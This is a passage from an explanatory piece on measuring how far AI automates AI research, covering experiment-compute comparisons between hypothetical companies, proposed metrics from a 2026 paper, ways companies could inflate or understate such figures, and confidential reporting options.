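| Experiment compute | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Large runs | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Share of experiments adopted | 2% | 1.1% | 0.75% |
| Average compute saving per adopted change | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Total saving per month | 10% | 22% | 6% |

Company Y runs more experiments and adopts 30 changes a month instead of 20, yet its methods improve more slowly. A reader could tell from its experiment compute and number of large runs that its runs had shrunk, and from the average saving that its discoveries had become smaller too. Company X has more than doubled its pace, which is a larger increase than a compute exponent of 0.45 predicts for a fixed staff. Its headcount and use of agents would help show whether its research labour had also grown.

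*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, including some of these figures. It suggests that companies track how they divide compute among training, experiments, internal agents and customers, how many researchers they employ on each team, and how those researchers spend their time. Another measure is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is close to the growth of A. None of the 14 is the number of experiments or the share that lead to an adopted change.

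Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure is enough. For example, compute's share of research spending can rise because agents have taken over people's work, but also because chips got more expensive or the company wasted them. Headcount can keep growing even as AI takes over most tasks, because the people doing the remaining tasks become more valuable.

If a company published only one figure, the rate at which its methods improve would probably be more useful than its experiment count. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

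### How companies could distort the figures

A company can easily inflate its experiment count by splitting one test into many short runs or by repeating runs with new random starting values. Publishing the total compute and the range of run sizes makes this easier to spot, but the other figures can be inflated too. A team can raise its adoption rate by testing only safe ideas or by dividing one change into five. It can exaggerate the gain from each change by comparing it with a badly tuned baseline or by reporting the best run without repeating it. To account for overlapping gains, the company could remove all of a month's changes at once and measure how much more compute training then needs, ideally close to the scale of its largest models.

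Companies may also want to look slower than they are. Chan and colleagues point out that a company worried about government intervention could understate how much of its research AI does. The same company might therefore define an experiment broadly for investors and narrowly for regulators. Fixed definitions would help, and so would having outside organisations collect the data.

Most of the useful figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate how a company divides its compute as highly sensitive, because it reveals both the company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. These totals would show whether experiment compute was growing, but they would hide differences between companies that could help researchers estimate the returns.

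Outsiders can also check claims about activity against public results, though these leave out whatever companies keep secret. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration in algorithmic records such as the speedrun's. It did find that by August the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and the discovery of mathematical results had sped up somewhat.
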